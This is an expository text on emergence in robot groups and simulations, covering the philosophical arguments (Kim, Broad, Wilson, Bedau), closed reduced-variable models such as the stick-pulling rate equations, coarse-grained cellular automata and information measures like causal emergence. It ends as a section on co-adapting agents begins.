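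1. Alarm depends on P. By a law of nature, any colony in state P is in alarm.
2. In the same way, any colony in state P* is in panic.
3. Suppose that alarm causes panic. Since P* is already enough for panic, alarm can bring about panic only by bringing about P*.
4. Alarm therefore has to act "downwards", on the states of the individual robots.
5. But P is enough for alarm, and alarm is enough for P*, so P is enough for P*.
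6. Alarm is not a middle link in a causal chain from P to P*, because P does not cause alarm. The two occur together.
7. P therefore explains both P* and panic, and alarm has nothing left to do.

Timothy O'Connor rejects the first two steps. In his view, the parts cause the emergent property and this takes time, so the conditions for alarm come before it. Panic then has no simultaneous base sufficient to produce it, and alarm can cause panic directly. O'Connor accepts that this violates supervenience. If some of the earlier causes work by chance, two colonies could match in every physical detail at one moment and still have different emergent properties.

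Paul Humphreys holds that when an emergent property forms, the properties it comes from fuse and stop existing separately, along with some of their powers. They would then no longer compete with the emergent property to cause its effects. The usual example of fusion is entanglement. The view has trouble with cases where the lower-level properties plainly persist, as they do in robots. An engineer can read each robot's heading, battery level and program state in the middle of a group manoeuvre, so these properties have not fused.

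Wilson describes another reply, in which the emergentist accepts that P is enough for P* but denies that P itself has the power to produce P*. P leads to P* only because it gives rise to alarm, which does have that power. This reply is consistent, but the emergentist must then deny *physical causal closure*, the principle that every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause. Strong emergence in Wilson's sense also requires denying this principle.

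Other philosophers think the argument rests on a mistaken idea of causation. On interventionist accounts, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. A warehouse manager who halves the number of robots in an aisle and sees a jam clear has good evidence that crowding caused the jam, whatever the robots' exact states were. But according to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this reply also reduces the need for ontological emergence, because large-scale causes then need no new powers.

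### Replaying a simulated run

For simulated robots, nobody has to settle the dispute about causation, because a more direct argument is available. Let s(t) be the complete state of a simulation at step t, which includes every robot, every object and the internal state of every controller. Let r(t) be the random numbers that the program draws at that step, and D the program itself. Then

s(t + 1) = D(s(t), r(t)).

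The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed. The program, the starting state and the seed therefore fix the entire run, including any behaviour that an observer could identify from the record, such as milling or signalling at the food. If someone repeats the run with all three unchanged, the robots will do the same things at the same steps.

The argument also applies to how the controllers are produced, because artificial evolution and reinforcement learning are programs too and draw their random numbers in the same way.

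Bedau argues that if a system's large-scale properties consist of the states and arrangement of its parts, a simulation that includes every chance event can derive all those properties. Weakly emergent behaviour can be derived this way by definition, so Bedau concludes that no behaviour can be both weakly and strongly emergent.

A replay derives the group's behaviour from rules for single robots and for contact between objects. One might object that it only produces a second instance of the behaviour, and Broad never denied that people can learn about a whole by watching one. But the computer needs no data from the first run, or from any other group of robots, to apply the rules at each step. A person could do the same with pencil and paper, and Broad's archangel could do it before the first run.

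Exact replay can be harder in practice. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. When a simulation runs on many processors, the order may vary between runs, and a difference in the sixteenth digit can grow until two robots that narrowly missed each other in one run collide in another. The order of the sums is one more fact about the parts, and a team that records it, or forces the program to use a fixed order, can replay the run.

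True randomness would not make the behaviour irreducible either. If a simulator took its random numbers from radioactive decay, nobody could forecast the run, but anyone with a record of the numbers could derive it. Chance and emergence are separate, although Karl Popper linked them, arguing that in a fully deterministic world nothing would be unpredictable in principle and evolution could not be emergent. A single radioactive atom decays at an unpredictable moment with no group involved, and Broad's trans-ordinal laws could hold in a world without chance.

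A programmer could build Broad's kind of emergence into a simulated world. Suppose the program contains a line that pushes every robot northwards whenever exactly eight of them stand in a ring. No experiment inside the simulation on single robots, pairs or rings of seven would reveal this push. It would be a trans-ordinal law to an observer who could study only the simulated robots, but someone with access to the program could read the line of code and replay the run as easily as any other. People can check whether a simulator contains such a line. The movement rule behind box surfing, for example, applied to each agent separately.

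### From simulated robots to physical ones

The replay argument needs further assumptions to apply to real robots, because no one has the source code of the physical world. It would be enough to assume that physical causal closure holds and that the laws physicists have found in small systems also hold in large ones. If both are true, the positions and movements of all the particles in a warehouse determine everything the robots do there, apart from pure chance.

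Many philosophers and scientists accept this premise, but not all. The present entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several dissenters:

- Nancy Cartwright argues that physicists have confirmed their fundamental laws only in small, carefully shielded systems, and that this gives little reason to think the same laws settle everything outside them. John Dupré is sympathetic to this view.
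- Robin Hendry argues that the quantum components of a molecule may not wholly determine its structure. His main examples are isomers, which contain the same particles in different structures. Eric Scerri replies that the molecule's interaction with its surroundings may settle the structure.
- The cosmologist George Ellis and the biologist Denis Noble argue that in many sciences, large-scale organisation has effects that cannot be traced back to the parts.
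- Carl Gillett holds that parts can have powers inside certain wholes that the laws of simpler groups would not give them.

Whether a robot group's behaviour is irreducible depends largely on where closure is supposed to fail. If Hendry is right, the molecules in a robot's battery have strongly emergent structure, but they have it whether or not the robot is in a group. The group's behaviour could still follow from the behaviour of the individual robots. Cartwright's argument is more relevant. She accepts that the laws hold in shielded systems like a circuit board in a metal case, but a dusty warehouse with forty robots is not shielded in this way.

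To derive what a group does from what its robots do, a robotics team only needs to assume that each robot in the group responds to the same light, contact and radio waves exactly as it would alone. The team can test this assumption, but not the stronger one that physics as a whole is closed.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether being in a group affects a robot in any way beyond the inputs it receives. They would record everything that reaches one robot's sensors and wheels during a minute in the group, then put the robot on a bench, feed it the same signals, push on its wheels in the same way, and compare its responses. If the responses match, the group added nothing beyond those inputs.

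If they differ, the most likely explanation is an unrecorded input. Layzell's circuits responded to computers across the room, and Thompson's depended on the temperature. The team would have to rule out such causes one by one. The difference would be better evidence of a new law if it appeared only when the robots were in a particular arrangement, vanished whenever one robot left, and recurred in every building and with different makes of robot.

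Wilson suggests looking for an apparent breach of a conservation law. Suppose ten robots can each push with 2 newtons, so that together they should be able to push a crate in one direction with at most 20 newtons. If the crate moved as though the force were 23 newtons, but only when the robots stood in one particular formation, the extra 3 newtons would supply 15 joules over five metres. If the batteries, the floor and the surrounding air had not lost this energy, physicists would need to explain where it came from.

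Wilson's precedent is beta decay, a form of radioactivity in which energy seemed to go missing. Physicists eventually explained it by the weak nuclear interaction, and Wilson takes this to show that scientists are willing to accept a new fundamental interaction that appears in something complex, such as a nucleus. But the history also shows that an undetected part and a new law can at first produce the same anomaly. Wolfgang Pauli accounted for the missing energy in 1930 by proposing a particle that nobody had detected, the neutrino, and Enrico Fermi's theory of the interaction came afterwards.

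Even a confirmed anomaly would not settle whether the behaviour is irreducible. In 1926 Stephen Pepper pointed out that one can always add the new behaviour to the laws for the parts, with a clause about what they do in the special arrangement. In Sydney Shoemaker's modern version, the parts have "latent" powers that show only in certain wholes. On this view, each robot pushing the crate always had the power to push harder in that formation. Philosophers call this the collapse objection, because the emergent power collapses into the powers of the parts.

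O'Connor replies that a law with an arbitrary exception is a poor explanation. If the parts behave differently exactly when a large-scale condition holds, a property of the whole is the better explanation unless the rival theory is equally elegant. Wilson proposes to call a power new relative to the known physical interactions if they do not provide it, even if the parts have it once a new interaction is counted. It would make little difference to a robotics team who is right, because the team would have had to discover the effect in the group either way.

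McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for new powers of this kind. Wilson considers this overstated, mainly because of a separate argument about free will, but agrees that strong emergence currently has little support in complex systems without minds. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that nobody can carry out the derivations from basic physics that would prove McLaughlin right, and that this practical difficulty should not count against the emergentist. Bedau goes further than McLaughlin, calling strong emergence scientifically irrelevant because a brute power of the whole would explain nothing further about how the whole works.

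None of the robot experiments described so far produced an anomaly of this sort. Where researchers looked for an explanation, as with the single file or the misleading lights, they found one in the sensors, the controllers and selection. The researchers were not measuring energy budgets, so they could have missed a small anomaly. But unpredictability and complicated feedback are not evidence of an anomaly. Wilson argues that Broad's generation could reasonably take them as signs of new laws until people built systems such as the Game of Life, which have both even though their rules are completely known.

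### Properties that need a wider view

Some writers claim that groups can have properties that are new in the world even though they are derivable. In *Emergence is coupled to scope not level*, Ryan says that a description of the whole can differ from a description of the parts in two ways, scope and resolution. *Scope* is the set of components and moments that a description covers, and *resolution* is the smallest difference it can represent. Ryan defines a property as emergent if it is present in the large-scale description and absent from the small-scale one.

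Ryan argues that if the two descriptions differ only in resolution, the property was already present in the finer one. For example, a coarse picture of a warehouse, which shows only the number of robots in each aisle, can be computed from a fine picture that shows every robot. By blurring the fine picture, an observer can therefore detect anything detectable in the coarse one. The right way of blurring may be extremely hard to find, but Ryan attributes that difficulty to the observer.

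When the difference is one of scope, however, Ryan calls the emergent properties "at least in part ontological". His example is the Möbius strip, a band twisted once and joined end to end, which has only one side. Every short piece of it has two sides, and so does the whole strip if a segment is missing, so examining the pieces more closely does not reveal the single side. That property belongs to the complete loop, regardless of who observes it.

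Secret sharing is a second example. Suppose the secret is the number 3. Someone picks the line y = 3 + 2x, gives one robot the point (1, 5) and another the point (2, 7), and tells both that the secret is the height at which the line crosses x = 0. Two points determine a line, so the robots can recover the 3 together, but a line through only one of the points can cross x = 0 at any height. The full scheme does the arithmetic with remainders, which makes every possible secret equally likely given one point, so neither robot has any information about the secret on its own, even though the pair determines it.

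Quinn and colleagues found through removal tests that their three robots travel steadily in formation only when all three are present. By Ryan's definition, this steady travel is a novel property of the trio, regardless of what anyone expected.

A property of the whole can be new compared with the parts taken separately, as Ryan says, without being irreducible. Ryan's description of the parts leaves out how they fit together, whereas Broad's archangel knows the arrangement and the general laws of composition. Anyone who knows how the pieces of a Möbius strip are joined can prove that it has one side, and anyone with the controller and a simulator can work out that three robots will travel.

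Ryan also makes the bolder claim that no mathematical model or simulation can reproduce a property that has never existed before. The argument is that a scientist could predict such a property only by extrapolating from earlier observations with a nonlinear rule. Many such rules fit the same observations, and only an experiment can show which is right. The prediction therefore cannot be certain, but neither can any other prediction about the physical world. Quinn and colleagues' simulator correctly predicted the single file before any physical robots had formed one. The argument does not apply to a purely simulated world, where the rules are given in advance and there is nothing to extrapolate.

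### Fewer powers instead of more

Wilson offers another modest form of ontological emergence, in which a feature is Weakly emergent if it depends on a base and has some but not all of the base's powers. For example, the exact arrangement of robots in a jam makes a delivery late, scratches one robot's bumper and presses on a particular floor tile. Of these effects, the jam as such causes only the late delivery. If two of the robots had swapped places, the bumper might not have been scratched, but the delivery would still have been late.

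Wilson concludes that the jam and the arrangement are two things because they differ in their powers. Kim's argument does not defeat this conclusion, because the jam and the arrangement both cause the delay through a single shared power, unlike two stones that hit a window at the same moment. The conclusion is also consistent with physical causal closure, because the jam has no power that the arrangement lacks.

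Critics ask why the jam should then count as an extra thing. If the arrangement already produces every effect, "jam" could be just a convenient word for many similar arrangements. Wilson admits that nothing in the account rules this out, but thinks that those who deny that things are as they appear bear the burden of proof. Observing the robots could not settle the question, since both sides predict the same movements and the same late delivery.

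### Whether weak emergence is only about knowledge

The status of Bedau's weak emergence is more disputed, because it concerns derivations, which people and computers carry out. Wilson argues that behaviour could be derivable only by simulation and still be nothing over and above the behaviour of the parts. If so, the definition does not describe a kind of metaphysical emergence. In Wilson's view, the striking patterns that such systems produce do not change this, because a pattern need not be independent of the things that form it.

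*Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) answers this and similar charges by arguing that the need for simulation reflects how the causes in a system are connected. In some systems the parts affect one another in such a tangled network that an explanation has to follow it step by step, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". The tangle exists whether or not anyone tries to explain it, and no natural being, meaning one without magical abilities such as infinite storage, could find a shortcut through it.

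In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain also argues from mathematics that when a limit provably applies to every possible knower, something in the world explains it. An irrational number is one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but this definition describes the number rather than a lack of human skill. Likewise, Georg Cantor proved that no one can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and mathematicians do not blame this on the limits of human intelligence.

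Berenstain also requires a weakly emergent state to be compressible, so that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. To keep this from depending on anyone's interests, Berenstain measures the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state. That length still depends partly on which programming language someone chooses, since changing the language can change it by up to a fixed amount. The difference hardly matters for a state with millions of cells, but it could determine whether a small pattern made by ten robots counts as compressible.

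A larger difficulty is that the comparison with Cantor needs a proof. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for predicting whether the robots in Floreano and colleagues' experiment will evolve to signal food or poison, or for predicting the outcome of any other experiment on evolved robots described here. Without such a proof, a robotics team knows only that it has not found a shortcut, which is a fact about the team rather than about the robots' behaviour.

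Even with a proof, the two sides would still disagree, because they mean different things by "epistemological". Berenstain counts a limit as more than epistemological if it holds for every observer, while Wilson counts emergence as more than epistemological only if the whole is distinct from its parts and has its own profile of powers. The same behaviour could therefore meet Berenstain's standard and fail Wilson's. Bedau concedes part of Wilson's view in an earlier paper, describing weakly emergent phenomena as reducible to the parts in both their existence and their causes. But Bedau also argues there that one kind, "robust" weak emergence, has a metaphysical autonomy.

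## What models with fewer variables keep and lose

A reduced-variable model tracks a few summary quantities instead of the full state of every agent or robot and its surroundings. Forecasts of the average mutation rate in Packard's model rely on this kind of model, as do forecasts of jams from the number of robots per metre of aisle. Such a model can greatly reduce the computation needed, but most ways of summarising a system discard something that affects what happens next.

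### Simplifying before or after

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe a condition that a summary has to meet if it is to predict its own future. They treat a theory as a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. Let a be the complete state of a group of robots, and E the rule that moves every robot forward by one step. Let Φ be a map that turns a complete state into a summary, for instance by counting the robots in each aisle. The summary has its own rule, F, which works only with the counts. The condition is

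Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a)).

The left side gives the counts after all the robots have moved, and the right side gives the new counts predicted from the old ones. If the two always agree, mathematicians say that the map commutes with the passage of time. The reduced-variable model is then closed, meaning that its own variables are enough to predict their next values.

The condition fails whenever two complete states have the same summary now but different summaries a step later, because no rule F can be right about both. Carroll and Parola point out that discarding information usually ruins prediction in this way, so a closed summary is a special case. Astronomers can predict the Earth's path around the Sun, for example, from the position and momentum of the Earth's centre of mass. They could not do so from an equally short list of facts about randomly chosen rocks.

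Carroll and Parola accept a summary that is accurate only to a certain precision, with a certain probability, or within a limited domain. Fluid mechanics, for example, is accurate only when there are enough particles. But they require the map to stay the same over time, because otherwise anyone could make the two routes agree by adjusting it after each step.

### Waiting, avoiding and "busy"

Suppose every robot in a group is searching, waiting for a partner or avoiding an obstacle. Each second, a waiting robot resumes searching with probability 0.1 and an avoiding robot with probability 0.5. To use one fewer variable, a designer merges waiting and avoiding into one state called "busy".

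If 10 of 20 busy robots are waiting and 10 are avoiding, an average of 1 + 5 = 6 will resume searching in the next second, a rate of 0.30. If 18 are waiting and 2 are avoiding, the average is 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, a rate of 0.14. The merged model is not closed, because it represents both cases as "20 busy" and so cannot give the right forecast for both.

Fitting the rate to data only postpones the problem. The next table compares the even mix over time, when no more robots become busy, with a merged model that keeps the initial rate of 0.30.

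| Seconds | Waiting | Avoiding | Busy in total | Busy according to the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The merged model is exactly right after one second but off by a factor of six after ten seconds, because the avoiding robots leave first and most of those that remain are waiting.

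The merged model works if the mix of waiting and avoiding robots stays constant. Suppose one robot a second starts waiting and one starts avoiding. The numbers settle at 10 waiting and 2 avoiding, and 2 of the 12 busy robots resume each second, a steady rate of about 0.17. A designer who measured this rate for a month could reasonably trust it. But if the arena becomes more crowded and three robots a second start avoiding, the numbers settle at 10 and 6, and the rate rises to 0.25. A model that still used 0.17 would mispredict the effect of crowding.

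Modelling waiting and avoiding separately fixes the fault completely. If the two probabilities had been equal, combining them would have caused no fault, because the mix of waiting and avoiding would not have mattered. The designer had the missing variable and chose to drop it, so this fix needs no new physical measurement, unlike the one for the wet warehouse floor.

### Carroll and Parola's types of emergence

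Carroll and Parola use the commuting condition to define emergence without mentioning surprise. Type 0 emergence requires only a closed summary, and the detailed theory need not divide the system into parts. Their example is classical mechanics arising from quantum mechanics, where entanglement prevents a simple division.

In Type 1, both theories describe parts, and each large part consists of particular small ones that are close together, meaning that they affect each other strongly. The two varieties of this type differ in the length of the shortest program that can compute the map from details to summary. The program is short for the density of a gas, which can be found by counting the molecules in a volume. For a glider in the Game of Life, the program is almost as long as a list of the glider's cells. Carroll and Parola suggest that behaviour tends to surprise people when the program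 is long, though its length does not depend on whether anyone is surprised.

Type 2 covers large-scale things that depend on scattered parts, as a treaty depends on people and documents in several countries. It also allows an extra influence on the parts that is zero in small experiments and appears only when the whole system is in a certain state. The imaginary simulator that pushed robots north whenever eight stood in a ring would be an example. Carroll and Parola count Type 2 as a form of weak emergence in the traditional sense, because the states of the parts still determine everything.

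Only Type 3 comes close to strong emergence. In this type, the large-scale theory contains variables that the states of the parts do not determine, so one detailed state can correspond to several large-scale descriptions. Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to expect this. A closed model of a robot group belongs to one of the other types, and whether its jams and queues count as real depends on one's view of what is real. Carroll and Parola favour the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer, that a pattern should be called real if it allows good predictions from very little data.

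### A rate equation for robots that pull sticks

The best-studied reduced-variable models of robots come from an experiment by Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, in *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*. Two to six Khepera robots with grippers drove around a circular arena 80 centimetres across, with four sticks standing in holes. The sticks were so long that one robot could raise a stick only half-way, then hold it until a second robot pulled it out or a set gripping time ran out. The experimenters wrote the controllers by hand, put each extracted stick back, and measured how many sticks the robots pulled out over time.

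A robot wastes its effort if its gripping time is too short, but if there are fewer robots than sticks and none ever lets go, each robot ends up holding a different stick and the work stops.

Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues modelled the experiment with differential equations. The simplest version, which Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse in detail, has only two kinds of robot, S searching and G gripping, out of a total of N. There are M sticks. Three events change the number of searching robots:

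1. A searching robot finds a free stick and grips it. There are M − G free sticks, and each searching robot meets any particular stick at a rate a, so this removes aS(M − G) searching robots per second.
2. A searching robot finds a stick that another robot is holding. Together they pull it out, and the robot that was waiting goes back to searching. Robots recognise a held stick only from some directions, about 35% of them, so this adds raSG robots per second, with r = 0.35.
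3. A gripping robot gives up, at a rate c. This adds cG.

The rate equation is therefore

dS/dt = −aS(M − G) + raSG + cG, with G = N − S.

The value of *a* follows from measurements on single robots. A robot drives at 8 centimetres per second and detects sticks in a strip 14 centimetres wide, so it sweeps 112 square centimetres per second. Dividing that by the arena's area, about 5,027 square centimetres, gives an *a* of about 0.022 per second.

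Lerman and colleagues then ask how patient the robots should be. The number of sticks pulled out per second is raSG, and because S and G add up to N, their product is largest when half of the robots are searching and half are gripping. Setting S = G = N/2 and dS/dt = 0 gives the best rate of giving up:

c = a(M − N(1 + r)/2).

With four sticks and two robots, c is 0.059 per second, which means a robot holds on for about 17 seconds on average. With four robots, the average is about 35 seconds. With six robots, the formula gives a negative number, so no rate of giving up achieves the even split, and the robots do best if they never let go.

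The switch between the two regimes comes at N = 2M/(1 + r), or 5.9 robots for four sticks. In *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon use this equation to correct the intuition that the switch comes when there are as many robots as sticks. If held sticks were ten times harder to recognise, so that r was 0.035, a group of 20 robots with only 16 sticks should still give up after a while. A model with very few variables thus gave its designers a better forecast than their own expectations did.

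### How the equations compared with the robots

Martinoli and colleagues compared four versions of the experiment, each with less detail than the one before: the physical robots, the Webots simulator, which computes each robot's path and sensor readings, a "microscopic" model and a "macroscopic" model. In the microscopic model, each robot has a state, such as searching or gripping, but no position, and random draws decide what it meets next. The macroscopic model replaces the individual robots with the average number in each of six states. The researchers took the encounter probabilities from geometry and from tests with one or two robots, so they did not tune the models to the results they were trying to predict.

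With five robots, Webots ran about 18 times faster than the physical experiment, and the microscopic model ran about 25,000 times faster than Webots.

The physical robots pulled out slightly fewer sticks than the simulated ones. Martinoli and colleagues attributed this to the grippers, which sometimes dropped a stick because of sensor noise or became entangled with each other, but they did not measure how often this happened. The models' accuracy varied with the size of the group. For two, four and six robots, the microscopic model agreed well with Webots but the macroscopic model did not. With 8, 16 and 24 robots, 16 sticks and an arena of four times the area, all three agreed well. With 200, 400 and 600 robots, the two models diverged again, and there were no Webots results to check them against.

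The evidence that the averaged equations describe physical robots is therefore indirect. Only two to six physical robots pulled sticks, in runs of about twenty minutes, each repeated three times, and the macroscopic model was weak for groups of that size. Where the model was accurate, it was compared with a simulator whose grippers never slipped. The two regimes appeared at every level, so the experiment supports the overall pattern the model predicted better than its exact numbers.

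### Where averages go wrong

One source of error is the use of averages in place of individual robots. The rate at which robots pull out sticks depends on SG, the number of searching robots times the number of gripping robots, and the model replaces the average of this product with the product of the averages. If two robots spend half their time both searching and the other half both gripping different sticks, then on average one is searching and one is gripping, so the model has 1 × 1 = 1 pair that might cooperate. But there is never such a pair, because both robots are always doing the same thing.

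Large groups usually stay proportionally closer to their averages. If each robot independently has an even chance of searching, the typical deviation in a group of six is 1.2 robots around an average of three, or 41%. In a group of 600, it is about 12 around an average of 300, or 4%. These larger relative deviations in small groups explain the failure with few robots, but not the failure with hundreds, which Martinoli and colleagues call counterintuitive. They suspect that the second failure comes from the approximations used to turn interactions between individuals into equations for averages, and they leave a full analysis to others.

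The equations also contain no positions. Any robot is equally likely to meet any stick, as though the robots hopped at random around the arena. This assumption caused no problems when Martinoli and colleagues rearranged the sticks in four ways in simulation, but it cannot hold when the arena is crowded. A robot occupies a detection zone with a radius of 10 centimetres, and the chance of meeting something is the total area of all such zones divided by the area of the arena. Once the small arena, with its wall and four sticks, holds eleven robots, this probability exceeds 1, which is impossible.

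Robots that carry objects to a common place crowd together even when the arena has plenty of room overall. In a model of robots that collect pucks, Lerman and colleagues set the rate of meeting another robot twice as high on the way home as elsewhere. They also had to make each avoidance manoeuvre last longer in larger groups, because robots in their simulations escaped one collision only to start another. With these changes the model agreed well with simulations of one to ten robots, but its designers had learned about the crowding from experiments, not from the equations.

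Memory causes trouble because the next state then depends on more than the present one. In the physical experiment a gripping robot gave up after a fixed time, so the number of gripping robots was not enough to predict how many would let go. Lerman and colleagues dealt with this by adding the robots' recent history. The chance that nobody comes to help within a gripping time T is

exp(−ra × the sum of S over the last T seconds).

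With one robot searching throughout and a gripping time of a minute, this is exp(−0.47), or 63%. The best gripping times for two and four robots are about 16 and 28 seconds, fairly close to the simpler model's 17 and 35, so memory made little difference to the answer here. In principle any memory can become part of a robot's state, but a controller that stores its last ten encounters with three kinds of object has 3^10, or 59,049, possible memories.

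*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) models simulated robots that choose between two options by exploring and then broadcasting their opinions. Basic rate equations for the share of robots that favour each option matched only the general shape of the simulation results. Equations that also distinguished exploring robots from broadcasting ones closely matched the numbers too.

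Ignoring differences between robots has the same effect as merging waiting with avoiding. If some robots let go after ten seconds and others after five minutes, a single average rate of letting go becomes wrong as soon as the mix among the gripping robots changes. The model needs a separate set of equations for each kind of robot. Ijspeert and colleagues found that mixed gripping times significantly raised the number of sticks pulled out when robots were scarce, but had a smaller or even harmful effect when robots were plentiful. Adding a simple signal between robots had similar results, but the probabilistic model then needed two extra parameters, which the researchers fitted to the data they wanted to predict.

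All these models assume a fixed controller. Learning changes the rates a, r and c, and evolution can change which states exist. Lerman and colleagues suggest that a rate equation could include the effect of improved skill on the group, but would not describe the learning. The stick-pulling controllers were hand-written flowcharts, so their states were easy to list. An evolved neural network does not come with a list of states, so its designers would have to find suitable ones by watching the robots.

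### Closed summaries of unpredictable automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for closed summaries of the 256 simplest cellular automata, the family that includes Rules 30, 90 and 110. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, gave each block a new, simpler value, and checked whether a new rule for the blocks would reproduce what the original rule did in N steps. They accepted only exact agreement from every possible starting row, which is the strictest form of the commuting condition.

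Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and equivalents. They do not know whether these rules have no closed summary or whether the search, limited by computing power, stopped too soon. There are already 65,534 ways to assign one of two values to each possible block of four cells.

With blocks of two cells, the search found a summary with two values for about a third of the rules. For randomly chosen automata with four kinds of cell, the same search succeeded about once in 16 million attempts, so luck does not explain the successes.

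Such a summary can lose detail, as Rule 146 shows. Under this rule, a cell is live at the next step if it was dead and exactly one of its two neighbours was live, or if all three cells were live. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block "full" if all three were live and "not full" otherwise. The blocks then obey Rule 128, in which a block is full only if it and both its neighbours were full at the previous step.

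The reason is that three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, and those only from nine. A block is therefore full after three steps exactly when all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were live at the start. The summary is exact, but it merges seven of the eight possible blocks into one value. In a random starting row, one block in eight is full. After three steps only one in 512 is, and after six steps one in 32,768. From then on the summary correctly predicts "not full" for almost every block, while the original pattern keeps changing.

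Rule 110 has a summary that predicts even less, although some questions about the rule's future are undecidable. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, though a starting row may contain it. If a block has the value 1 when it is 01010 and 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the next stage onwards. This summary satisfies the commuting condition perfectly, but it predicts only that the rule will not produce 01010. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the example as trivial.

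Other summaries keep more. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld treat Rule 184 as a one-lane road on which a car moves forward if the next place is empty. They summarise each pair of places by the number of cars in it (zero, one or two). This model is closed, and it shows free-flowing traffic, empty road and jams. It loses only the position of the car in pairs that contain exactly one. They also studied a universal automaton with 14 kinds of cell and found a summary with four kinds, none of which ever changes. This summary records three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything that happens around them.

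Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of discarded information. Some differences between blocks soon disappear and have no long-term effect. For Rule 110 with blocks of 12 cells, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 block values for this reason and still reproduce the rest of the pattern. Other differences have large effects in the original system but never appear in the summary. In Rule 146, for example, changing one cell can alter the pattern over an ever wider area without changing which blocks are full.

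They also argue that almost every automaton has a closed summary if the blocks are large enough. Their evidence comes from numerical trials with up to 10,000 rules per setting, and they say they cannot prove the link they propose. Part of that evidence concerns sequences that never reappear, like 01010, so the claim includes many summaries that would not be useful.

This is good evidence that a system without a shortcut can still be predictable in some respects. It is weaker evidence that designers can predict what they care about, because the automata are deterministic, every cell follows the same fixed rule, and the researchers took whatever summary the search produced. A robotics team usually starts with a question, such as whether aisle four will jam, and needs a summary that answers it.

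A related disagreement is whether closure belongs to the system or to the observer. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats a level of description as well defined if it is closed, but lists closure among the subjective characteristics of emergence. Israeli and Goldenfeld hold that closure belongs to both, because the system determines which summaries are closed and people choose among them according to their interests. With the merged robots, too, the designer was free to invent the category "busy", but whether it worked depended on the probabilities 0.1 and 0.5.

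### Measuring whether a summary is enough

The commuting condition gives a yes or a no, while most summaries of robots are somewhere in between. Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on information theory. One is *dynamical independence*, which Barnett and Seth set out in a 2023 paper that Carroll and Parola cite for ways to quantify emergent patterns. It asks how much the full details would add to a forecast made from the summary alone. In a version that looks back only one step, the measure is

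D = H(next summary | summary) − H(next summary | summary and details),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A closed summary has D = 0.

For a busy robot from an even mix of waiting and avoiding robots, the chance of searching next is 0.30, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether the robot is waiting or avoiding reduces this to 0.73 bits on average, so D is 0.15 bits. If 90% of the busy robots are waiting and 10% are avoiding, D falls to 0.06 bits, because "busy" then nearly always means waiting. The full measure also uses past summaries, which would help here because a robot that has been busy for a long time is probably waiting.

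A summary with a low D is not necessarily useful. The total number of robots in a sealed arena never changes, so its current value predicts its later values perfectly and D = 0, as with the empty summary of Rule 110. D also depends on the conditions under which the data were collected, as the two mixes show.

*Causal emergence*, a theory that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, makes a bolder claim, that a summary can be more informative about causes than the full description. Its original measure, effective information, supposes that someone sets a system to each of its n states equally often and sees how much this reveals about the next state:

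EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ).

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all starting states i.

Suppose a robot moves at random among three bays, with an equal chance of being in any of them next, while a fourth bay traps any robot placed in it. Each of the first three bays contributes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the trap contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the effective information (EI), which is the average over the four bays, is 0.81 bits. Merging the three open bays leaves two states, "free" and "trapped". Each always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit. By this measure, the two-state description is 0.19 bits better than the four-state description.

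The gain comes from changing the starting odds. The first calculation starts the robot in the trap a quarter of the time, and the second starts it there half of the time. If the four-bay calculation also starts the robot in the trap half of the time, and in each open bay a sixth of the time, it gives 1 bit as well. With the same starting odds, a summary can never carry more information about its next value than the full description does about the next full state. A defender can reply that someone who acts on the merged states would naturally try each equally often. But then the extra information reflects how that person intervenes as well as how the robot works.

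Hoel revised the theory in 2025, in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which calculates what each scale of description contributes to a system's causes. Anyone who applies measures like these to robots must also choose which summaries to compare. There are 115,975 ways to merge the states of a controller with only ten, even before considering positions or the states of other robots. A team forecasting jams can shorten the search by considering only summaries that include the number of robots in each aisle.

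## Why agents that adapt to one another are harder to forecast

The rate equations for stick-pulling robots assume that each robot's controller does not change. In *co-adaptation*, several agents evolve or learn at once, and each one's success depends on how the others behave. When one team of robots changes its behaviour, it also changes which behaviour scores well for the other team. A model fitted to the robots' current behaviour can therefore be wrong a week later, even if the bodies, the arena and the scoring rule stay the same. In hide-and-seek, for example, locking the ramps was a good defence only until the seekers learned to ride boxes.

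### One turn of rock, paper, scissors

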